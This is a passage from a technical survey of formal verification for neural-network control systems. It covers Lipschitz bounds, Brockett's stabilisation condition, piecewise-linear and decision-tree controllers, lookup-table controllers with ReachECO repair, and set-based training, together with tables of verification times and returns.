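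A test on a real drone showed that a Lipschitz bound can be too loose as well as too tight. In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) used a small network to predict how air pushed down by the rotors disturbs a landing, and a conventional estimator to correct the network's prediction errors. Their stability proof needs a Lipschitz bound on the network because a steeper network feeds tracking errors back into the control loop more strongly.

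| Lipschitz bound | Height error, normal landing | Height error, unfamiliar slope nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

Choosing a bound of 0.5 instead of 1.0 increases the error by about a third of a centimetre in familiar conditions and reduces it by almost a centimetre near the slope. The errors at 0.2 and 2.0 varied widely between landings, so those averages are less reliable. The bound applies only to the disturbance prediction, and the rest of the controller can respond more steeply.

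No single value of L suits every task. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports Lipschitz constants of about 0.2 to 1.3 for robot policies that push a T-shaped block and about 11 to 15 for policies in a simulated kitchen. These numbers also depend on how the designer scales the inputs and outputs. The best slope can also vary from state to state within one task, so a single global limit can exclude the optimal policy, as *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out.

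The pendulum, Pong and imitation experiments show that a moderate bound can reduce return only slightly. They measured resistance to errors and did not run a closed-loop verification tool, so they don't show how much more such a tool could prove with the bound in place.

The designer can also smooth the certificate without limiting how steeply the controller responds. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, tightening the Lipschitz bound on part of the certificate network from 16 to 1 enlarged a pendulum's certified region from 232 to 1,511. Each setting was trained only once, and according to the paper, too tight a bound can make training and verification fail.

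### Systems that no continuous controller can stabilise

Requiring continuity can make a task impossible. Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that some systems have no continuously differentiable state feedback that stabilises them at a chosen point, even though a sequence of commands can steer them there. Kvalheim and Koditschek explain in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) that the result also holds for feedback that is merely continuous. A plant x′ = f(x, u) can have stabilising continuous feedback only if the values of f include every sufficiently small velocity vector.

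To settle at zero, a single state variable must increase when it is negative and decrease when it is positive. If its velocity varies continuously with its value, the velocity must therefore take every small value between positive and negative. In higher dimensions, the proof uses a topological argument instead.

The unicycle, a standard model of a wheeled robot, fails the condition. It has a position (p, q) and a heading θ, and the controller chooses the forward speed v and the turning rate w:

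p′ = v cos θ,  q′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = w.

Suppose the robot should come to rest at the origin with heading zero. The condition requires a small sideways velocity to be possible, with p′ = 0, θ′ = 0 and q′ slightly above zero. For headings near zero, cos θ is not zero, so p′ = 0 forces v = 0, which makes q′ zero too. The robot can still reach a spot beside it by driving back and forth, as a driver does when parallel parking. But no ReLU, sigmoid or tanh network that reads only the current state can make the robot settle at the origin with heading zero from every nearby start.

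For the unicycle, unlike x′ = x + u³, accepting a small error does not solve the problem. Kvalheim and Koditschek extend the condition from points to sets, which rules out continuous feedback that stabilises the unicycle on a small solid ball of positions and headings around the target. Their result does not rule out continuous feedback that stabilises it on a ring-shaped set.

A finite-time requirement can avoid the difficulty. The competition's simple car model cannot move sideways either, but three tools proved that a continuous network drives it into a small box around the origin within ten seconds. The requirement covers only a tiny set of starting states, and the car does not have to stay in the box afterwards.

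A designer who needs the robot to settle can give up continuity. Sontag explains that if commands can bring a system to its target from every starting state, without large detours or unbounded commands near the target, then some state feedback that is allowed to jump can also stabilise it. *Small-time stabilization of nonholonomic or underactuated mechanical systems* (2019) instead keeps the feedback continuous but lets it depend on time as well. For a network, this means adding a clock input, which the verifier must also cover. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) proposes stabilising the probability distribution of the state, which is a weaker guarantee because individual trajectories need not converge.

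### Steering round an obstacle

An obstacle can force a controller's output to jump even if the robot can move freely in every direction. Sontag describes a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of a barrier. The dog should go left from some positions and right from others, so its choice must switch somewhere between them. More formally, a continuous feedback law can bring a system to rest only from a set of states without holes, and the space around an obstacle has a hole in it.

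The competition's navigation problem avoids this conflict because its robot always starts in the same small square, so a continuous network can send every trajectory around the same side of the obstacle. If the starting positions formed a loop around the obstacle, no continuous state feedback could bring the robot to rest at the origin from all of them.

A network can approximate the jump with a steep slope. If the steering command runs from −1 for full left to 1 for full right, a controller with Lipschitz constant L needs a transition at least 2/L wide. With distances in metres, that is 20 centimetres for L = 10 and 2 centimetres for L = 100. Somewhere inside the transition the steering command is zero, and the robot may drive straight at the obstacle. A larger L allows a narrower transition but also loosens the limit on the reachable set.

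A tool can verify a controller that has a true jump by treating each side of the switch as a separate case. The competition's vertical collision-avoidance controller jumps between advisories. At each step, CROWN-Reach bounds the networks' scores and checks that only one advisory can be selected. If two could be selected, a sound tool would have to follow both, and the number of cases could double at every step.

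Near a jump, small measurement errors can also make the command flip back and forth. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* still constructs a discontinuous feedback for a close relative of the unicycle that tolerates small measurement errors, as well as errors in carrying out the commands, if the controller samples the state in a suitable way.

### Do differentiable activations make verification easier?

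The competition's TORA problem is sometimes a tempting test of this, because it pairs one plant with several networks. A cart on a spring carries a rotating weight, and the controller turns the weight to steady the cart. Sasaki and colleagues report these verification times, in seconds:

| Controller | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | stay within limits for 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
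| Sigmoid | reach a goal within 5 s | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.043 |
| "Tanh" | reach a goal within 5 s | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.040 |

JuliaReach was about 450 times faster on the sigmoid controller than on the ReLU one, but the ReLU controller's starting set has more than 400 times the volume. JuliaReach split that set into 240 boxes, each slightly larger than the entire sigmoid starting set. It also had to cover 20 control steps for the ReLU controller, compared with 10 for the sigmoid one. Each ReLU box took 0.27 seconds, so the time per box and control step was almost the same for both controllers, about 0.014 seconds for ReLU and 0.015 for sigmoid.

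The activation function could still matter. Sasaki and colleagues say that JuliaReach has trouble controlling the approximation error for the ReLU network, and a sigmoid network might have needed fewer boxes to cover the same large set. The table doesn't show whether this is true, because nobody ran the sigmoid controller from that set.

CROWN-Reach was faster on the ReLU controller, even though that controller had a larger starting set and a longer horizon. This may be because the ReLU controller had to stay inside a box four units wide, which leaves more room for loose bounds than landing in a goal 0.3 units wide.

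The sigmoid and "tanh" controllers make a fairer comparison because they share a starting set, horizon and goal. All four tools were faster on the "tanh" controller, but it's unclear which activation its hidden layers use. The competition report's problem description lists sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output for both networks, while its results for two of the tools label the "tanh" controller "ReLU/tanh". The results slightly favour ReLU if the hidden layers are ReLU, but if they are sigmoid, the two networks differ only in their weights and the times can't be used to compare activations.

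A fair comparison would train many networks of each kind for the same task, match their size, return and steepness, and verify them from the same starting set. Steepness matters because a sharp sigmoid can make a Taylor-based tool fail even though it is differentiable everywhere.

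## What does it cost to make a controller small or built from simple pieces?

How hard a controller is to verify depends on the number and complexity of its parts, as well as its steepness. Engineers can make verification easier by shrinking the network or replacing it with a function made of simple pieces, such as flat planes, the branches of a decision tree, or a grid with one fixed command in each cell.

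### Smaller networks

*Pruning* deletes weights or neurons that contribute little, and *quantisation* stores the remaining numbers in a few bits each. *Distillation* trains a small network to copy the commands of a larger controller. Engineers mostly use these methods to save memory and power, but removing a neuron also means the verifier has one fewer to bound or split.

Shrinking a controller can reduce its return only slightly. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026) cites two studies that pruned 95 per cent or more of a controller without harming its return. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) combines narrow layers with low precision on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Two or three bits per weight were enough for all five. The layers could shrink from the standard 256 neurons to 16 for the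 one-legged Hopper and the Humanoid, 64 for the four-legged Ant and 128 for the two-legged Walker2d, but HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, needed all 256.

"Enough" is a generous standard here, because a small network passed if its mean return was within one standard deviation of the full-precision mean, and returns on some tasks vary a lot between training runs. The median return fell by about a third on Hopper, a sixth on Ant, and 3 to 9 per cent on the other three tasks.

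Kresse and Lampert designed these networks for small chips and did not verify them. Low precision may not help a verifier much, because rounding inside the network turns a continuous function into one with many small steps. A tool built for ReLU networks would have to add the rounding error to its bounds.

A compressed controller needs its own safety proof. In ACAS Xu, 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, reproduce the original table of turn advisories in a thousandth of the space, but Bak and Tran showed that the networks can cause collisions.

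Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the original table, so the collisions don't show that compression caused the problem. In one collision, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within the system's range of about 60,000 feet, but it is too slow to get clear. Compression probably isn't the cause there, because a table with the same range might well fail too. Another collision looks more like a fault of the networks. A few seconds before impact, the intruder's bearing passes from −π to π, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory flips from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran call this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

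### Using a small network to verify a large one

The small network can also stay out of the vehicle. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), Xiang and Shao keep the large network as the controller and use the small one only in the proof, so the controller loses no performance. They need a guaranteed limit on how far the two networks can disagree:

ρ = the largest value of ‖Φ(x) − Φ̂(x)‖ over all inputs x in the allowed set,

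where Φ is the large network and Φ̂ the small one. To compute it, they join the two into a single network. Both halves read the same input, extra layers that copy their input unchanged pad the shorter half, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary open-loop tool can then bound the output of the joined network. This happens once, before the reachability analysis begins. At each control step the tool computes the small network's possible commands and widens that set to allow for the disagreement.

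In a test, Xiang and Shao replaced a car-following controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five neurons. The computing time over 300 control steps fell from 12.4 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

The published method mistakenly widens the small network's output set by ρ/2, when the definition of ρ requires the full ρ. For example, if the large network always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ρ is 1, but widening the small network's output by 1/2 does not reach 1. The reported reachable sets may therefore be too small to count as a proof. Using the full ρ is a simple correction that should hardly affect the computing time, but it makes the bounds looser. In the car example, ρ is 1.02 and the car in front brakes with a command of 2, so the corrected analysis would have to allow for an error about half as large as the braking command. The tool also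 treats this error as a new disturbance at every step, because it no longer tracks how the error depends on the state.

### Piecewise-linear laws

Linear *model predictive control*, an important class of controllers, can be put in piecewise-linear form with no loss of performance. At each step, a model predictive controller plans several steps ahead by searching for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective, subject to limits on the commands and states. It applies the first command and then plans again. In the linear version, the plant is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear inequalities.

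A one-step example shows where the pieces come from. Take the plant xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u, the cost (x + u)² + u², and a command limited to the range from −1 to 1. Without the limit, setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives u = −x/2. With the limit, the best command is

- 1 if x is below −2,
- −x/2 if x is between −2 and 2,
- −1 if x is above 2.

Two ReLU neurons reproduce this law exactly:

u = 1 − ReLU(x/2 + 1) + ReLU(x/2 − 1).

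The same thing happens with more variables and longer plans. If we know which limits the best plan touches, the remaining conditions are linear equations, so the command is a linear function of the state. A different set of limits gives a different linear function, and the boundaries between the corresponding regions of states are flat. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) points out that a ReLU network has the same piecewise-linear form. A large enough ReLU network can also represent any continuous piecewise-linear function, because any such function is the difference of two convex functions, each the maximum of several linear functions, and ReLUs can compute maximums using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

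Every proof about the original control law applies to an exact copy. The closed loop is also piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can analyse it without approximating the plant.

The difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose the plan covers ten steps with one command each, and each command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. That allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and a plan of twenty steps allows about 3.5 billion. Many combinations never occur, but limits on the state add more. *AReN* (2019) uses a count of the combinations of constraints that can be active together to choose a ReLU network large enough to represent the control law.

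Storing the law as a list means storing every region and its formula. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) recommends deep ReLU networks because the number of regions they can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the memory they need grows only linearly. For example, the two-neuron function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

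rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times takes 20 neurons and gives a zigzag with 1,024 pieces. These pieces all follow one pattern, though. A small network can't match an arbitrary law with thousands of unrelated pieces, so in practice the designer often trains an approximation and needs an error bound such as ρ. Compact storage doesn't shorten the proof either, since a verifier that works through the pieces one by one still has to visit all of them.

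None of this extends to nonlinear plants in general. The best control law for such a plant may curve or jump, in which case flat pieces can only approximate it.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one state variable with a threshold at each branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a command. The states that lead to a given leaf form a box. If the plant is linear, the closed loop is piecewise linear with one piece per leaf, and a logic solver can check it directly.

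Good trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore extracted them from trained networks. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of those states.
3. Draw a training set from all the states so far, favouring those where a mistake is expensive.
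4. Fit a new tree to that set.

The weight of a state s in the third step is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network expects from s, Q(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first, and the minimum runs over all actions. When a pole is about to fall, the wrong push forfeits all later reward, so the weight is large. When the pole is nearly upright, either push will do. A small tree can then use its few branches on the states that matter.

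On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score of 21. Without VIPER's weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. The network it copied takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. Bastani and colleagues then measured how far the state could change before the chosen move changed. This took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a network with the same seven inputs, Reluplex, a verifier of the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

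They also proved closed-loop properties on smaller problems. In a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, a 31-node tree scored the maximum in all 50 test games. But the logic solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree loses. The original network does not lose from that position, though it may lose from others. Either adding one branch to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the fault, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. An engineer can read a 31-node tree and see where to add the branch, which is rarely possible with a network.

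A three-node decision tree kept a pole upright on a moving cart with a perfect score, but its safety proof covered ten time steps of a linear approximation to the system. The tree also kept the cart moving, so Bastani and colleagues proved stability for a different tree, extracted from a classical controller. That proof also used an approximate model of the system, and it certified a region extending at least 0.03 from the balance point in every variable.

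The only result on a larger robot is for HalfCheetah, where a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4 per cent. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for this tree. The network that the tree copied was weak by later standards, since the floating-point controllers in Kresse and Lampert's experiments score about 11,500 on HalfCheetah. A tree that copied one of those might lose more, or need many more nodes.

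Later work on trees has mostly looked for smaller ones. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that they grow too deep for a person to follow. Other researchers train trees directly instead of copying a network, but according to Kresse and Lampert, it is unclear whether this works for robots with many state variables and continuous commands.

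### One command per cell

A piecewise-constant controller divides the state space into a grid and gives one command in each cell. Kresse and colleagues describe earlier tools based on this idea. Trainify (2022) refines the grid during training until the controller meets its requirement, while BBReach (2024) trains on a fixed grid and then runs a reachability analysis. A 2023 variant uses a linear formula in each cell instead of a constant, which allows larger cells.

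The verifier looks up the command for a cell, applies the plant equations to the cell and splits the result along the grid lines, so it never has to bound a network. In the earlier worked example, the plant is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5c. Suppose the command is c = −m, where m is the state rounded to the nearest 0.1. For states between 0.85 and 0.95 the command is exactly −0.9, so the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Applied cell by cell to the whole starting set from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact. For the two-neuron network it gave [−1.5, 1.5], because it ignored how the command varies with the state. That causes no error here because the command is constant within each cell.

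This makes the controller less precise. After five steps the state is within 0.05 of zero, and then it stops moving because the command in the central cell is zero. A grid ten times finer would bring the state ten times closer to zero, but would have ten times as many cells, or 10ⁿ times as many with n state variables.

Rounding an ordinary network's inputs has the same effect, and Bak and Tran used it on ACAS Xu, whose designers had compressed a table into networks. Rounding lets a verifier treat those networks as a table again. Bak and Tran start from the collision states and compute which states could have led there one second earlier under each advisory. They then run the networks once on each grid cell in that set and keep the cells where the networks give that advisory. They repeat these steps until no cells remain, which proves safety, or until they reach a permitted starting state.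 The size of the networks hardly matters because the method uses only their outputs.

Bak and Tran's proof took far less computing time than an earlier analysis of a similar system, which took 227 processor-hours with networks half as wide and fixed aircraft speeds. At the same speeds, their proof took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. Their proof for fast aircraft checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It covers only the system with rounding, so an operator who relies on it has to deploy the rounding too.

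### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert's Differentiable Weightless Controllers are piecewise-constant by construction, yet gradient descent can train them. They are "weightless" because they contain no weights to multiply by. The standard version turns sensor readings into commands in four stages:

1. Scale each reading and compare it with 63 thresholds, which lie closest together near the average value. Each comparison gives a 1 if the reading is at or above the threshold and a 0 otherwise. With thresholds −1, 0 and 1, for example, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0. This is a *thermometer code*, since the ones rise with the reading like the liquid in a thermometer.
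2. Feed these bits to 1,024 lookup tables. Each table reads six of them and outputs one stored bit. Six bits have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so a table stores 64 bits and can represent any true-or-false function of its inputs.
3. Feed the results to a second layer of about 1,024 tables.
4. Divide the second layer's outputs into one group for each command, count the ones in each group, and convert the count into a number.

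The formula α(k/g − 1/2) + β converts the count k into a command, where g is the number of tables in the group and α and β are learned parameters. A final tanh keeps the command within its limits. For HalfCheetah, which has six commands, each group has 171 tables, so k ranges from 0 to 171 and a command can take 172 different values.

A lookup table has no useful gradient for training, because its output either stays the same or jumps. The method instead estimates an artificial gradient from how the stored bits differ between input patterns. It also learns which six bits each table should read. Ordinary networks estimate future reward during training and are discarded afterwards. Up to the standard size, training took less than three times as long as for a floating-point network, except on Humanoid, where the many sensor readings made it slow to learn which bits each table should read.

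The table gives median returns over ten trained controllers of each kind. "Low-bit" refers to the 2- and 3-bit networks described earlier.

| Robot | Floating-point network | Low-bit network | Lookup tables, 1,024 per layer | Lookup tables, 256 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.6k | 4.7k | 5.7k | 4.5k |
| Hopper | 2.8k | 1.9k | 3.1k | 3.3k |
| Humanoid | 6.2k | 6.0k | 6.1k | 5.7k |
| Walker2d | 5.0k | 4.7k | 5.0k | 4.6k |
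| HalfCheetah | 11.5k | 10.5k | 7.5k | 7.1k |

On four of the five robots, the standard lookup-table controller matches the floating-point network. On HalfCheetah it loses 35 per cent of the network's performance; the robot still runs, but more slowly. The low-bit network loses only 9 per cent there, so low numerical precision alone can't explain the lookup-table controller's loss.

Most of the gap on HalfCheetah is due to the network's size. Its return kept rising as Kresse and Lampert added tables, while the other four robots gained little beyond 256 to 512 tables per layer. With 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per reading, HalfCheetah's median return passed 10,300, close to the low-bit network's and about 10 per cent below the floating-point network's. At that size, learning the wiring between the two layers would have required 1.6 billion parameters, so Kresse and Lampert left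 it random.

The floating-point baseline is itself small. Kresse and Lampert describe it as having a single hidden layer of 256 neurons, though their count of over 70,000 multiplications per command on HalfCheetah fits two such layers better. Even two layers would make a modest network, so matching it does not show that lookup tables could match the best controller of any size. The results also depend on the training algorithm. Those in the table are for soft actor-critic. With PPO, another algorithm, the lookup tables had a median of 1.3k against the network's 2.4k on Walker2d, but 1.6k against 0.7k on Ant.

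The controller is attractive for verification because it is an exact digital circuit. The chip computes the same true-or-false functions that the verifier analyses. This removes the mismatch between proofs that assume full-precision arithmetic and hardware that rounds, provided that the proof also covers how the sensors produce their readings. Kresse and Lampert measured return, speed and energy use in their experiments, but did not verify any controller.

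### Repairing a circuit after a failed proof

If a proof fails for an ordinary network, the designer usually retrains the network, perhaps with the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Retraining changes the network's commands everywhere and can cause new failures. In a lookup-table controller, the designer can change the command in one cell without affecting the others. ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, automates such repairs.

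The hard part is finding the right cell. If a car hits an obstacle, the last command before the collision may not be the mistake, because the car may already have been going too fast to stop. ReachECO therefore searches backwards:

1. Follow boxes of states forward, looking up the command for each cell, until some box could reach an unsafe state.
2. Try other commands from that box.
3. If none of them is safe, go back one control step and look for a command there that allows a safe continuation one step longer. Repeat as necessary.
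4. Choose new commands that satisfy every requirement found so far, stay close to the original ones where possible, and run the forward analysis again.

The last step needs a constraint solver to choose the commands, because two failures may call for different commands in the same cell. ReachECO also stores the regions where it has shown that no available command can prevent a later failure, so it does not have to search them again.

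The repair adds little to the circuit. The thermometer code already shows which cell the state is in, so a few logic gates can detect the repaired cells and add a stored correction to the output.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon, and that the procedure always stops, though it may return "unknown". If ReachECO's bounds are tight enough to prove that some repair is safe, it will find one, provided it tries every command and the solver does not run out of time.

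This version of the car-following task has two state variables, the gap and the relative speed, and the car in front keeps a constant speed. Five controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they never crash, with no time limit, from about 96 per cent of the states in the tested range where braking can still prevent a collision. Their average return rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because crashes carry a heavy penalty. Making the controllers provably safe did not reduce their return, but the original controllers were poor. The simulation also makes collisions easier to avoid than they would be in a real car, because it allows relative accelerations of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity.

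The experiment compared ReachECO with other ways of repairing a controller. Some methods started with a formula for all the states from which a crash is unavoidable, while others had only a definition of a crash.

| Method | Given in advance | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | unavoidable crashes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining the lookup tables | unavoidable crashes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
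| Retraining a ReLU network | unavoidable crashes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network | unavoidable crashes | not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO | crashes only | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining a ReLU network with a safety reward | crashes only | no | 47 s | 41% |

The patched ReLU network changed the fewest commands, partly because it was safer to begin with. The verifier could not check it because the patch gave the network a structure the tool does not support.

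Kresse and colleagues note that no entry in the 2025 competition proved the spacecraft docking controller safe over the full starting set, even for 40 control steps. They trained three lookup-table controllers for the same plant and speed limit, and proved that each keeps the spacecraft within the limit until it docks, from a starting set larger than the competition's. The analysis covered more than 850 control steps and took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no repair, one needed changes to five table cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 of roughly 689 million cells. After repair, their returns were 1 to 3 per cent below that of the competition's tanh network, a gap about the size of the variation between runs.

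This is good evidence that designing for verification can make a proof feasible with little loss of capability. It doesn't show which change was responsible, since the new controllers differ from the competition's in both training and form, and the analysis used different software. The competition's own controller has still not been verified.

**Driving past obstacles.** The third plant is a car with four state variables that must pass two obstacles. Its controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed at the third control step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells. The original commands there may have been dangerous in rare cases that the simulation missed, or they may have been harmless but the bounds were too loose to prove it.

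### Why the walking robots remain unverified

None of these studies verified a MuJoCo controller. The lookup-table experiments measured returns on robots without proving safety, and the safety proofs cover plants with only two or four state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge ahead.

The grid is one obstacle. A small box of states that straddles one threshold in each of four dimensions falls into 16 cells, and the verifier has to follow each piece separately. HalfCheetah's controller takes 17 inputs, so a similar box can fall into 2¹⁷, or 131,072, cells after a single step. The plant is another obstacle, because the equations of motion change abruptly when a leg strikes the ground. ReachECO relies on bounds derived separately for each of its three plants, none of which involves contact.

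HalfCheetah is also a case where increasing return can make proofs harder. The larger circuit that recovers most of the lost return has 255 thresholds per reading instead of 63. With 17 readings, it has about 17 billion times as many possible cells.

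## Can training make a controller easier to verify?

A verification tool may bound one network's outputs much more tightly than another's, even if both networks have the same layers and give the same commands. A designer can therefore keep an ordinary network, instead of replacing it with a tree or a grid, and train it towards weights that make it easier to verify.

In the earlier worked example, with the plant xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5c and starting states from −1 to 1, the two-neuron controller c = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals −x, but linear bounds with a lower slope of 1/2 put the next state in [−0.75, 0.75]. With different weights, the same network can compute

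c = 1 − ReLU(x + 1),

with its second neuron switched off. This also equals −x everywhere in the starting set. But x + 1 is never negative there, so the bounds are exact and the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The two controllers differ only below −1, where the command of the new one stays at 1.

### Putting a bound into the loss

Training computes a loss, such as the expected return with its sign reversed, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers it. Interval, zonotope and CROWN bounds are formulas in the same weights, so software can differentiate them in the same way. The designer adds the bound to the loss:

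total loss = task loss + λ × (size of the bound).

A larger penalty weight λ tightens the bound but reduces task performance. The penalty only discourages wide bounds, so a sound verifier still has to check the finished network.

The choice of bound matters a great deal. Suppose the controller is c = −wx, built as w times the two-neuron formula, and training can change only w. If the state starts within r of zero, the true reachable set after one step has radius |1 − w/2|·r, which is smallest at w = 2. For w between 0 and 2, the two kinds of bound give

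intervals: (1 + w/2)·r,

linear bounds with a lower slope of 1/2: (1 − w/4)·r.

Gradient descent on the linear bound raises w to 2, which brings the state to zero in one step, but on the interval bound it lowers w to zero, which turns the controller off. The interval bound doesn't account for the command opposing the state, so it is tightest when the controller does nothing, and only the task loss can keep training from ending at w = 0.

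### Training with sets of measurements

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add sets to a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The *actor* is the controller, and the *critic* predicts the return that will follow a given command. The method assumes that each measured variable may be wrong by up to ε, and it repeats four steps:

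1. Measure the state and draw a box of radius ε around it.
2. Pass the box through the actor as a zonotope, which gives an enclosure of all the commands the actor might choose.
3. Send the centre of this enclosure to the plant, with some random variation for exploration, and record the reward and the next state.
4. Update the critic, then update the actor so that the centre moves towards commands with a higher predicted return and the enclosure shrinks.

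The actor's weights change to increase

Q(s, centre) − (η/ε) × (sum of ln(width) over the commands),

where Q is the critic's prediction and η sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments both η and ε are 0.1, so halving the range of one command is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 units of return. A more expensive version also passes the set of commands through the critic and penalises the range of predicted returns.

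Each box in this method covers one measurement and one pass through the actor. The method does not propagate the box through the plant, so training does not compute a reachable set over several control steps. For the controller c = −wx, the commands span a range of 2wε, so a smaller w lowers the penalty. The method therefore works much like a Lipschitz penalty applied near the states the controller visits, with a similar loss of capability. A simulated drone trained with the actor-only version flies to its target height more slowly than one trained normally.

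Wendl and colleagues score each controller by its guaranteed return. They use CORA to compute the reachable set at each step, then add up the rewards of the worst state in each set. They tested four tasks with two to six state variables and trained five controllers per method. Set-trained controllers could tolerate measurement errors up to nine times larger before the guarantee failed. With small errors or none, the actor-only version can score below ordinary training. They plot these returns without giving numbers, but describe the loss near zero error as slight for moderate values of η. Very large values slowed learning or prevented it from reaching a good controller.

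On the navigation task, ten training episodes took 2.4 seconds with ordinary training, 4.4 seconds with the actor-only version and 12.4 seconds when the sets also passed through the critic. For the full 2,000 episodes, that is about 8, 15 and 41 minutes. The overhead can be much larger on harder tasks such as the Hopper robot, where even the actor-only version took almost eight times as long as ordinary training.

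### The navigation pair

The 2026 competition has the clearest comparison of the two kinds of training. Sasaki and colleagues supply two controllers for the navigation problem described earlier, which has four state variables and 30 control steps. One controller was trained on single states and the other on sets. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output, so any difference in how hard they are to verify comes from the weights. The training study ran a similar comparison with other tools. The table gives verification times in seconds, and a dash means the source reports no run.

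| Tool | Competition, ordinary training | Competition, set training | Training study, ordinary training | Training study, set training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 | no proof | 4.5 |
| immrax | – | 33 | – | – |
| NNV | – | – | no proof | 1,903 |

CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach cut the starting square into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one, so each piece could be about 26 times larger in area. Its time fell only sixfold, probably because it works on many pieces in parallel and the extra ones add little time. JuliaReach failed to verify the ordinary controller but verified the set-trained one in eight seconds.

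On this task, actor-only set training takes about 400 seconds longer than standard training and shortens a single proof in CORA by about as much. The times come from different machines, so the comparison is rough, but a designer who expects to verify a controller more than once would probably recover the extra training time.

The competition report gives no returns for either controller. The training study's curves show a higher guaranteed return for set training as the measurement error grows, but the study describes hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and may have used different networks. Even a full table of returns would reveal little about safety here. At each step, the reward subtracts the robot's distance from the goal, measured as |x| + |y|, and a further 1 if the robot is inside the obstacle. The distance penalty at the obstacle's far corner, (2, 2), is already 4, so a controller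 might increase its return by cutting through the obstacle if that saves time.

CORA and CROWN-Reach verified that both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every allowed starting state. Under the competition's requirement, then, set training made the proof much easier but did not make the robot safer. However, the competition assumes perfect measurements. When Wendl and colleagues added small measurement errors, trajectories of their ordinary controller hit the obstacle, while CORA proved that their set-trained controller avoids it. Set training can therefore also improve a controller's behaviour under the kind of error included in training.

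This comparison uses one pair of networks, and training runs vary. Neither source reports how the verification times would change if each method produced ten controllers instead of one.

### Training on the reachable set itself

A loss can also cover the whole closed loop. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use no reward from the environment at all. At every training iteration, CROWN computes a box around the reachable states at each step of the horizon, and the loss adds up several properties of these boxes:

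- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal;
- the overlap with the goal, which training increases, and with the obstacles, which training reduces;
- the volume, found by multiplying the widths of the box in every dimension;
- the change from one box to the next late in the run, which encourages the boxes to settle.

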